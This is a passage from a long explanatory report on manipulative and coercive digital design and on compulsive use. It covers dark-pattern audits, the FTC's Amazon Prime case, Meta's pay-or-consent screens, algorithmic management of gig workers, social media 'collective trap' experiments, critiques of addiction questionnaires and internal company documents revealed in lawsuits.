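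Two European figures from 2023 differ just as widely. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports that a sweep found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. A study for the European Commission (2023) used mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, and found dark patterns on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps.

| Audit | Sites | Method | At least one dark pattern |
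|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | About 11,000 shops | Crawler reading text, then manual coding | 11% |
| European Commission sweep | 399 shops | Officials looking for three kinds of pattern | 37% |
| Consumer authorities, 2024 | 642 subscription services | Officials | 76% |
| Privacy authorities, 2024 | Websites and apps | Officials making privacy choices | 97% |
| European Commission study | Most popular websites and apps | Mystery shoppers | 97% |

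The studies used different methods, so these figures do not show that dark patterns became nine times as common after 2019. The crawler covered only product, basket and checkout pages, and it missed patterns that depend on colour, size or position. The later auditors could see the whole screen, and they chose sites where they expected problems, such as subscription services. They also did not all look for the same patterns.

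In the newest EU sweep, officials checked 314 online traders during the Black Friday sales, according to Ireland's consumer authority (CCPC, 2026). They found that 36 per cent tried to add optional items to customers' baskets. Four in ten of those, or about 14 per cent of all the traders, did so without clearly asking. Mathur and colleagues had found items sneaked into baskets on only seven of 11,000 sites. Some of this difference may be real, but most of it probably comes from what each audit could detect and what it counted.

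Manual audits are slow, so researchers have started to use AI agents that can click through a site on their own. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used one to test the websites of 456 data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. California law entitles people to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent followed each site's procedure for requesting this data, stopping before it submitted the request, and found unnecessary barriers in about half of the procedures it completed. Some brokers demanded a government ID or a biometric check, and others required people to download a separate app.

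An identity check can also protect people, since without one a stranger could ask for Marta's file. Deciding which checks go too far takes judgement, and even trained people disagree. Two human coders had an agreement score of only 0.52 on the first 20 sites, which rose to 0.74 on the next 20 after they discussed the difficult cases. The agent missed about 60 per cent of the hidden information that the humans found. It also could not complete about a fifth of the procedures, often because the browser software failed or a bot-detection test blocked it.

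### Tricks and obstacles

A total like 1,818 combines designs that affect people in different ways. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) uses a scheme that distinguishes sneaking, which hides or delays relevant information, from obstruction, which makes a task needlessly difficult, and from forced action. In Prunkl's terms, a fake countdown timer threatens Marta's authenticity because it gives her a false belief, though she remains free to shop elsewhere. A membership that she can end only by telephone threatens her agency because it makes cancelling harder, even if it doesn't mislead her.

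Some designs both mislead customers and make it harder for them to leave. Mathur and colleagues describe an outdoor-goods shop that gave customers the impression they could "cancel anytime", but disclosed only in its terms of service that they had to cancel by phone.

Only 37 of the 1,818 patterns restricted people's choices in this way. On 31 sites, memberships were hard to cancel, and six sites made people open an account or accept marketing emails to continue. This small number is not evidence that such designs are rare, because most obstacles appear after people sign up. The crawler imitated shopping but never bought anything, so it had no membership to cancel and could find a blocked exit only where the site's own text described one.

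None of these audits measured how the designs affected customers. An auditor can record that a cancellation process has four pages, but not how many people gave up on the third or whether they minded. Auditors are also alert, patient and paid to keep looking, while customers may be tired or distracted. Experiments have measured effects on customers, but these vary too much between designs to estimate the overall effect from the number of websites. Finding a dark pattern does not settle whether it is illegal, and the 2024 consumer sweep did not report on legality. Court cases give a fuller picture of single companies because regulators can obtain internal documents.

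### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that renews automatically. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and then made it hard to cancel (FTC, 2023). Quartz reports that customers could join in one or two clicks, and that the disputed cancellation process was in place from 2016 to April 2023.

Leaving took longer than joining, and according to the FTC, Amazon made the cancellation process difficult to find. The complaint, as quoted by Vice, describes a button labelled "End Membership" that only opened the cancellation process. Members then went through several pages of alternatives. Lesley Fair writes that these pages offered a lower price, suggested turning off automatic renewal, or invited the member to stay. Members had to get past every offer before they could cancel. According to the complaint, the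 process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they hurt profits. Vice also cites internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, showing that cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Amazon introduced the process.

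That figure is the closest the case comes to measuring an effect on customers, but it is ambiguous. Some of the people who stayed may have been pleased to get the lower price, while others gave up or believed that selecting "End Membership" had ended their membership. Separating these groups would have required asking people who started to cancel but didn't finish whether they still wanted to leave. A comparison of cancellations before and after a change also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

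Amazon said in 2023 that the FTC's claims were false. The case went to a jury on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on the fourth day (Goodwin, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives whom the FTC had also sued owed nothing but must comply with the order for three years. California Insider notes that Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by PBS, the company said it had always followed the law and that "we work incredibly hard to make it clear and simple" to join or cancel.

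Some customers were due automatic refunds of up to $51, and Amazon had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million others whom its enrolment or cancellation practices may have affected. The 30 million figure is therefore not a count of people who tried to leave and failed. Amazon's new duties include letting people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, according to Consumers' Checkbook.

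Amazon made it harder for members to exercise their right to leave, but this was not coercion in Wertheimer's sense, because they had a reasonable alternative to giving in, which was to click six times. The process was an inconvenience for people who finished it. It was closer to a trick for people who clicked "End Membership", assumed they had cancelled and closed the page, because they went on paying for a membership they had decided to end. "Coercive design" fits the case well because the obstacles made leaving harder than necessary, though not impossible.

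The number of clicks is a poor measure of how hard a service is to leave. MediaPost reports the FTC's complaint that Amazon's revised cancellation process of 2023 took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, about as many as before. *Redesigning Trust* (2026) cites earlier research warning that click counts may not capture the difficulty people experience. A process with three misleading buttons may stop someone from cancelling when six plainly labelled ones would only be tedious.

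### Paying or consenting at Meta

Amazon customers could leave and lose only Prime, but in November 2023 Meta required EU users of Facebook and Instagram to let it use their personal data for personalised advertising, pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements, or leave the service.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms to ask for consent before they combine people's data from different services. As SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains, people who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The Commission decided in April 2025 that Meta's choice between consent and payment did not provide such an alternative, and fined the company €200 million.

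By then Meta had already changed its screens, adding an option with less personalised advertisements in November 2024. According to BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, this option appeared late in the sequence, its wording was unclear and slanted, and the design suggested that people could ignore the later steps. After the fine, Meta said it would make only limited further changes, and RTÉ reports that the Commission warned Meta in June 2025 that it could face daily fines.

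In December 2025, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta had agreed to let people choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's networks, presumably because the earlier option came so late in the sequence of screens. BEUC's *Meta changes to ‘pay-or-consent’ user flow must remove all dark patterns* (2025) replied that the screens then in use were "littered with behavioural techniques" and asked for the less personalised option to appear at the start. BEUC also criticised the 2026 version.

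The Digital Markets Act gave EU users a right to a third option, which Meta's original choice withheld. Meta therefore made them worse off than they were entitled to be, which is the first half of Wertheimer's test. In a country without such a law, an identical screen might not meet this condition and could be seen as just a hard bargain, because it would be difficult to say that users had a right to more. Running a social network costs money, and few people think that a newspaper coerces its readers by charging those who refuse advertisements.

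The other half of the question is whether people had a reasonable alternative to giving in. Someone who could easily afford the subscription had one, and so did someone who hardly used Facebook. It is much less clear whether someone with little money did, if their family and friends arranged everything there. The Commission did not need to settle this, because a company can break the Act without coercing anybody.

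Under the 2026 arrangement, users no longer have to choose between paying and giving full consent, so the complaint is now about how Meta presents the options rather than what they are. The change increases users' external autonomy, although the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues suggests that it may not change many people's choices.

### Work assigned by algorithm

People designed Amazon's and Meta's screens in advance, whereas software decides from hour to hour what work app-based drivers and couriers are offered and what it pays. In *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch examines seven companies in the United States (Amazon Flex, DoorDash, Favor, Instacart, Lyft, Shipt and Uber) and says that six of them use algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

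Usually, the app offers a job and the worker accepts or declines it. The company records how many jobs each worker accepts, each worker's customer ratings and whether they deliver on time. Human Rights Watch found that these records affect how often workers get later offers and how profitable those offers are. A worker with a poor record may also lose access to the app, which the companies call deactivation. Workers described losing their accounts without an explanation or a useful way to appeal.

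These findings rest partly on interviews with 95 American platform workers between 2021 and 2023. Interviews are a good way to learn how workers experience a system, but 95 of them cannot show how common an experience is, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Workers also can't see how the algorithm assigns jobs. If a courier declines an offer and gets no others for an hour, the system may have penalized them, or demand may have been low.

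Uncertainty about the rules can be enough to control people. If a courier suspects that she won't be offered the next three jobs if she declines this one, she will accept it whether or not she is right. Because the rules are secret, she can't find out by asking, and testing them would put her income at risk.

The companies reply that they offer flexibility, and for some workers they do. A student who delivers meals on Saturdays can ignore the app during exams and lose very little. A poor acceptance rate is only an inconvenience to him, and he can refuse low pay. The same app has much more power over a full-time courier who needs this week's earnings to pay the rent. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes Graeme Franes, a bicycle courier in Scotland who had to rely on friends and family when a broken arm from an attack kept him from working for six months.

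Whether the full-time courier is coerced depends on what the company owes her, which its own contracts partly determine. The companies classify their workers as independent contractors, so in many countries they do not have to provide a minimum wage or social security. But a contractor is normally free to turn down a job. If the company cuts her later offers because she did, it takes away a freedom that comes with the status it gave her. If it wants the right to make her accept jobs, it should treat her as an employee, with the protections employees have. When she also has no other way to pay the rent, her situation plausibly meets both of Wertheimer's conditions. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to coercion.

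*Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (Sathuluri, 2026) reports a broader accusation by Human Rights Watch, that the companies use algorithms to extract labour systematically while evading their legal obligations. The effects on workers fit this description, but interviews with workers cannot establish what the companies intended. Establishing intent would require the software's objective and records of what happened to workers' offers after they declined jobs.

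The problem extends beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, published in May 2026, also discusses companies such as the German firm Delivery Hero, whose subsidiaries operate across the Middle East and North Africa. Governments were then negotiating an international treaty on gig work, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Gig work treaty must ensure fair pay and conditions* reported that they expected to finish in June.

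### What people would pay for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether many people stay on social networks only because everyone else does, rather than because they like them, which is the usual explanation. More than 1,000 American college students took part in its experiments on TikTok and Instagram.

The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other people kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people who had asked for that much or less. A student who would leave for $40 therefore had no reason to ask for $80, because she might miss an offer of $60.

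Next, they asked how much users would need if the researchers were also asking all other participating students at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked about switching off the accounts of all participating students at once, including the user's own. Students could say that they would need money to accept this, or that they would give up money to make it happen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for current users:

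| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while the researchers ask others to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

An economist who saw only the top row would conclude that TikTok makes its users better off by $55 every four weeks. The bottom row suggests that the average user would rather it weren't there. Both can be true because being on TikTok is worth $55 more to this user than being off it alone, but $24 less than a campus without it. Being the one person who is missing is therefore much worse than nobody being there:

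Cost of being off TikTok while others use it = 55 + 24 = $79

The same sum for Instagram is $47 + $6 = $53. The researchers also asked people why they kept using a platform they wished to see switched off. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users gave as their main reason. Fewer people mentioned addiction.

To check whether the students were only expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps and found that people valued having them around. This rules out the possibility that the questions themselves produce negative answers. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the students were expressing a dislike of social media, since hardly anyone disapproves of maps.

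Students may also have doubted that the joint deactivation would happen. According to the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, the researchers promised to carry it out at a university if they recruited two thirds of its students. Participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram, high enough for them to take the question seriously. Those who thought it more likely were keener to deactivate the platform.

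A larger concern is that the answers depend on which question is asked. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some would enjoy a month's break together and then want to come back. For Instagram, 46 per cent put a negative value on having it, while 57 per cent preferred a world without it. The participants were also all American college students, who use these platforms heavily and live close to the people they are afraid of missing. Other users, such as pensioners who follow gardening videos, might have answered quite differently.

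Even so, the results weaken a common defence of the platforms, that people who dislike them are free to leave. A student can leave Instagram but can't make her friends leave too, so she can't choose alone the option that many users like best. This is not coercion, because nobody has threatened her. Raz's idea of adequate options describes her situation better, although $53 over four weeks suggests that the loss from leaving is real but bearable. Meta's European users who refused both the data sharing and the subscription would have faced a similar loss on leaving, and Meta did not have to show it on the screen.

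Companies can design their products to put non-users at a greater disadvantage. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Apple's messaging service, which shows texts from people without iPhones in green instead of blue, so that everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have one.

Switching a platform off for everyone would also restrict choice. The average Instagram user would pay $6 to be rid of it, but 54 per cent of users did not put a negative value on it, so the average reflects strong feelings in a minority. A ban would give that minority what it wants at the expense of the rest. *Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2026) discusses design rules and ways for people to coordinate as alternatives. Marta's friends, for instance, could agree to move their birthdays and lifts to a group text on the first of the month if enough of them promise to switch, and those who like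 the videos could keep watching them.

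## Surveys and clinical measures of compulsive use

More students mentioned fear of missing out than addiction as a reason for staying on platforms they wished would disappear. Researchers also rely mostly on self-reports to find out how many people struggle to stop.

### Six components and a cut-off

Researchers usually measure social media addiction by adapting questionnaires about established addictions. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) list the six components of substance addiction on which these questionnaires are based: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. The most widely used questionnaire, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one statement for each component. People rate how often each statement has applied to them over the past year, from 1 ("very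 rarely") to 5 ("very often").

In 2012, the psychologist Cecilie Andreassen and colleagues suggested two cut-offs for addiction on an earlier version of the scale, which asked about Facebook. The lenient cut-off counts people as addicted if they answer 3 ("sometimes") or higher on at least four of the six statements. The strict cut-off requires this on all six.

The table applies these rules to two invented people: the retired man who happily watches chess videos for six hours a day, and Marta, assuming her late nights have become so regular that her work suffers.

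| Component | Statement, in brief | Chess viewer | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thinks about it a lot | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance | Feels an urge to use it more and more | 3 | 2 |
| Mood modification | Uses it to forget problems | 3 | 2 |
| Withdrawal | Gets restless without it | 3 | 2 |
| Relapse | Has tried to cut down and failed | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict | Has let it harm work or studies | 1 | 5 |
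| **Total** | | **16** | **18** |
| **Lenient rule** | 3 or more on four statements | **Addicted** | **Not addicted** |
| **Strict rule** | 3 or more on all six | **Not addicted** | **Not addicted** |

The lenient rule counts the man who is happy with his viewing and misses the woman who keeps trying to stop. Only the relapse statement mentions a wish to cut down, and it has no more weight than the others. In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) use evidence from the Bergen scale and another leading questionnaire to argue that these two of the six components should no longer count as signs of a problem. This makes sense, because people with a new hobby also think about it a lot and want to do more of it.

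The choice of rule can greatly change the results. Suppose that 40 per cent of people answer 3 or higher on each statement, and that their answers to different statements are unrelated. The lenient rule would then classify about 18 per cent of them as addicted, and the strict rule 0.4 per cent (0.4⁶). Real answers tend to be correlated, which narrows the gap, but a prevalence figure is still hard to interpret without its cut-off.

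### What the diagnostic manuals include

The eleventh edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) includes gaming disorder. People with this disorder have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite the harm it does. A diagnosis normally requires that this has lasted at least a year and seriously impaired their family life, work or another important area. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, lists gaming disorder only as a condition for further study (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026, *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*). Both manuals recognise gambling disorder but not social media addiction, as Gunschera and colleagues (2026) also report.

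Because compulsive social media use has no official diagnosis, researchers lack a good way to check their questionnaires about it. They can compare an alcohol questionnaire with psychiatrists' diagnoses of the same people, but for social media they have to rely on comparisons with measures such as personality traits and reported hours of use. The lack of a diagnosis does not prove that nobody has the condition, since the American diagnostic manual did not class gambling with the addictions until 2013.

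### How many people have a problem

The largest survey is Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, a study run in collaboration with the World Health Organization's European office. In 2022, nearly 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 took part in 44 countries and regions across Europe, central Asia and Canada. About 11 per cent showed signs of problematic social media use, which meant answering yes to at least six of nine questions about symptoms. That was up from 7 per cent in 2018. The 2022 figure was 13 per cent for girls and 9 per cent for boys.

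The increase is easier to interpret than the level because the survey used the same questions both times. But the pandemic occurred between the two surveys, and children may also have become more willing to describe their use as a problem.

Other estimates vary widely. Eken and colleagues cite studies that put problematic internet use at 6 to 7 per cent of the world's population, and gaming disorder at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the people studied and the criteria. For social media, rates reach 34 per cent in some samples.

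### Addicted to friends

That last figure appears in Satchell, Fido and colleagues' *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, which parodies this kind of research. The researchers took four questionnaires about social media and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends", producing 37 statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They recruited 807 people, mostly in Britain, and tested the new scale with the field's own methods. Answers were fairly stable over four weeks and were related to personality and risk-taking in plausible ways.

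Under the lenient rule, 69 per cent of participants were classified as addicted to their friends. In an article published by the University of Derby, some of the researchers call this "surely an incorrect inference" but point out that other researchers use the same procedure to identify social media addiction. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly made a similar joke in 1995, when he coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in a satirical list of diagnostic criteria.

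Defenders of the original scales can fairly reply that the parody is more lenient than the Bergen scale. A 3 means "sometimes" on the Bergen scale but "neither agree nor disagree" in the parody, so someone who answered 3 to all 37 of the parody's statements would be classified as an addict even under the strict rule. They can also point out that people scored an average of only 2.37 out of 5 on the statements about friends disrupting their lives, compared with 3.34 on those about thinking of friends and wanting to see them. A rule that required disruption would probably have classified far fewer people as addicts.

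The parody is therefore a strong objection to treating enthusiasm as a symptom, but it does not show that people are wrong when they say social media is ruining their studies.

### Feeling addicted

Many people who call themselves addicted have few of the symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes a survey of 380 American Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Of the users surveyed, 18 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, and 5 per cent agreed substantially. Only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

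Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to this gap. Over a three-year period, they found 4,383 American news articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". These counts show that journalists prefer the word "addiction", but not that readers picked it up from them. People also use the word loosely, as when they say they are addicted to chocolate without claiming to have a disease.

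In a second study, researchers prompted some of 824 Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction, then asked all of them how much control they had over their use and whom they blamed for any overuse. The prompted users felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. This suggests that the label itself can do some harm. But the participants answered soon after the prompt, and their answers don't show whether the effect lasted or made them less able to stop.

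The 2 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it represents about eight people and depends on a cut-off, as higher estimates do. The psychologist Martín-María (2025) considers the participants' average age of 44 the study's most important limitation and recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30.

Gunschera and colleagues looked for signs of addiction in behaviour instead of asking about symptoms. Like the trial of warm and cold chatbots, their work distinguished wanting from liking. In one experiment, 95 young adults repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in return for time on TikTok or Netflix, and were about equally willing to work for either. They liked TikTok less, which left a gap between wanting and liking, but they did not show the heightened wanting that the theory of addiction predicts.

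A second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The researchers sometimes made TikTok less appealing by removing its colour and sound. An addict should keep working for a reward that has lost its appeal, when other people would lose interest. The group that felt addicted was no more persistent than the other, and scores on the Bergen scale were unrelated to any of the three signs of addiction the researchers measured.

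These results count against the comparison with drugs, but not decisively. The data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the two groups did not differ in wanting as if they did. Neither group became less willing to work for the grey, silent TikTok, although both liked it much less, so the measure of wanting may not be sensitive enough. And if Anderson and Wood are right that most people who say they feel addicted are not, the "addicted" group may have contained few addicts. Gunschera and colleagues say that the distress people report is real and deserves support, but they doubt that addiction is the right explanation for it.

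### Children followed for four years

Answers to these questionnaires may be useful even if they do not measure addiction. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 4,285 American children who were about ten when the study began. In the study's second, third and fourth years, the children rated statements about their use of social media, phones and video games. One statement was "I feel the need to use social media apps more and more" (quoted in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*). The researchers then grouped the children by how their scores developed.

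By the fourth year, about 5 per cent of the children had shown suicidal behaviour (preparations or attempts) and nearly 18 per cent had reported suicidal thoughts, according to WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows*. Children whose addictive use of social media had increased were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose scores stayed low, and children with high scores were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at the start of the study was unrelated to any of these outcomes.

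Relative risks can sound more alarming than the underlying numbers. About 40 per cent of the children had high or increasing scores for social media. If their risk of suicidal behaviour was roughly 2.2 times that of the other children, and the overall rate was 5 per cent, then about 7.4 per cent of them showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 3.4 per cent of the others. That is a serious difference, but more than nine in ten of the children with high or increasing scores showed no suicidal behaviour.

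The study cannot show that addictive use caused the harm. An unhappy child may turn to a phone for comfort, and bullying or trouble at home may lead to both heavy phone use and despair. The researchers adjusted for other differences between children, but could do so only for those the study had measured. The last questionnaire about screens came in the same year as the outcome, so the timing doesn't help establish cause either.

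The questionnaire itself also contributes to the link. Children with more problems are more likely to agree with the statement "I play video games so I can forget about my problems", so they will tend to score higher even if games do them no harm. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Phone Addiction and Suicidal Behaviors in Adolescents*, surveyed 27,070 Chinese adolescents to explore whether phone addiction leads to suicidal behaviour through poor sleep, depression and anxiety. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so its results fit the opposite order just as well, with depressed adolescents sleeping badly and turning to their phones.

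The finding about screen time is weaker than the headlines suggested, because the researchers measured total screen time when the children were about ten but followed addictive use up to the year of the outcome. A child's habits may have changed by fourteen. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use*, which tracked screen time in the same cohort over three years, found that social media use was associated with depression, especially among heavy users, but not with anxiety.

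"Addictive" is also a doubtful name for what the study measured. For mobile phones, about half of the children were in the high group and another quarter were in the increasing group. Together these groups cover three quarters of children, which is no more selective than the parody, which found that 69 per cent of people were addicted to their friends. Still, the answers help identify children who are more likely to be in serious trouble, and a parent or doctor can act on this warning without knowing what causes what.

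### Young people and AI companions

Surveys of AI companions have mostly measured how many people use them, not how many cannot stop. The largest recent one, by Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians who had a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

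*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), from the smaller outlet Crossmap News, describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of those surveyed said they had an AI companion, and most of this group found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. The agreement between the two surveys is reassuring, but "companion" is a loose term that could cover both a chatbot someone confides in every night and one they talked to twice out of boredom.

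In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) notes that the study used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, which limits how well the participants represent their countries. A fund run by Pinterest, itself a social media company, also supported the study.

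The study's results on scrolling raise a problem for the addiction questionnaires. Six in ten participants said they often or always scrolled when they were lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people. The Bergen scale counts using social media to forget one's problems towards addiction, but for many of these young people it may be an ordinary way to get through a bad evening. However, watching short videos was the only online activity linked to lower life satisfaction after the researchers allowed for other factors, so scrolling may bring relief without improving their lives.

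Home life mattered far more. Young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a parent or carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with none of these. Anyone who compares heavy and light users without adjusting for such differences may mistake the effects of poverty or family conflict for effects of heavy use.

### If most heavy use is habit

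Even if Anderson and Wood are broadly right that most heavy users have a strong habit and only a few per cent have anything like an addiction, the rest may also have lost some autonomy. Use can be compulsive without causing the serious impairment that a diagnosis requires. Someone who loses forty minutes of sleep most nights to videos she would rather not watch is unlikely to meet any clinical standard, but she is not in control of that part of her evening.

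Her loss is much smaller than that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but many more people share it. The experiment with time limits attributed nearly a third of use to self-control problems, though most of the adults in it were presumably not addicts. A company could truthfully say that 98 per cent of its users are not addicted and still keep a large share of them up later than they want, although users who are content with their habits have lost nothing.

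The distinction also matters for treatment. J. John Mann, one of the psychiatrists behind the study of American children, says that in addiction, partial access can quickly reinforce the problem, which would be a reason to keep some children off an app altogether. Gunschera and colleagues warn that abstinence-based treatments may fail if the problem is not an addiction. Martín-María relays milder advice for habits, such as turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight and setting the screen to grey. A grey screen may not reduce use much, since people in the TikTok experiment worked just as hard for the grey, silent version, even though they liked it less.

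If every heavy user is called an addict, people who could change a habit may come to believe they can't, while a real addict who is told she merely has a habit may blame herself each time she fails to change it. Researchers could avoid some of these mistakes by asking people directly how much they want to use an app, whether they have tried to use it less, and what happened when they did, since Marta and the chess viewer would give very different answers.

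## Company documents, trials and regulators' findings

Some companies have asked their own users whether they have tried to cut down on using the product. Outsiders seldom see the answers unless a court or regulator makes the company hand them over. Lawsuits and investigations have revealed internal research, e-mails and executives' sworn testimony.

In lawsuits, lawyers pick the company documents that help their case, so a damning sentence may not reflect what most employees thought. Cross-examination can expose an evasive witness but can't show how a user's life would have gone without the app. Civil courts also require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which leaves room for many mistakes.

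### What employees wrote about habit and harm

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published passages of the complaint that the state had failed to black out properly. According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers wrote that this can take less than 35 minutes, because videos can be as short as eight seconds, and that an average user is likely to become addicted after that. The arithmetic is right, but a habit is not the same as an addiction, so the lawyers' conclusion doesn't follow.

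The passages about time limits are better evidence. TikTok introduced a prompt that appeared after a teenager had spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. In the company's own test, the prompt reduced average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or by 1.4 per cent. In *Digital Addiction*, limits that adults set for themselves reduced use by 16 per cent, so a time limit can do far more than this one did. TikTok's staff also planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. Elsewhere, they wrote that compulsive use goes together with anxiety and poorer memory and interferes with sleep, work and school.

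TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. That is a fair objection to relying on one employee's stray remark, but a weaker answer to a measured drop of a minute and a half, unless the company has since built a more effective tool.

TikTok gives a milder account in its 2025 risk report, which EU law required it to produce. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the company accepts in the report that its recommendations may contribute to extended use, and that watching many similar videos may harm people even when every video complies with its rules. Its main remedy is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but it does not state how much repetition the software allows. As evidence that the remedy works, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking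 its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't show that the software works, because it deals with videos that don't break the rules. The company measures the tools it offers users by how many people adopt them, so a time limit that saves 90 seconds a day could look like a success if enough people used it.

In Meta's best-known document, a slide from 2019, employees wrote that Instagram makes body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal made the slide public in 2021, and *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) says the newspaper's reporting prompted the states' investigation of the company. Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most of those girls thought Instagram made no difference or helped. That context matters, but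 the narrower claim is still a good reason to worry.

In 2020, Meta's researchers ran Project Mercury, their own study of people who left Facebook for a week. According to court papers that became public in November 2025, these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The company said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after leaving. The published deactivation experiments have a similar weakness, but the much larger one that Meta's researchers helped to run later that year found a small effect in the same direction. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what we know about Facebook's effects and is more informative about how the company handled an unwelcome result.

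Other documents concern growth. The states' 2023 complaint quotes a December 2015 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted the time users spent to rise by 12 per cent over three years. He has since testified that the company no longer gives its teams such goals. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes two documents that a Los Angeles jury saw. One read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." In the other, employees reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

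Asked about these documents, Zuckerberg said that safety had always been a priority and wondered why people would "keep using the product" if they were not having a good experience. This is the defence that the research on engagement most directly undermines. In the model where users have an impulsive and a reflective self, the longest visits are worth nothing to them. Many students also kept using Instagram while wishing it would disappear from their campus.

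### One user before a jury

The woman whose case produced that testimony appears in court papers as K.G.M. and in news reports as Kaley. She was 20 at the time of the trial and had started using YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at 11 according to Michigan Public, or at nine according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026). In 2023 she sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, claiming that their products had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

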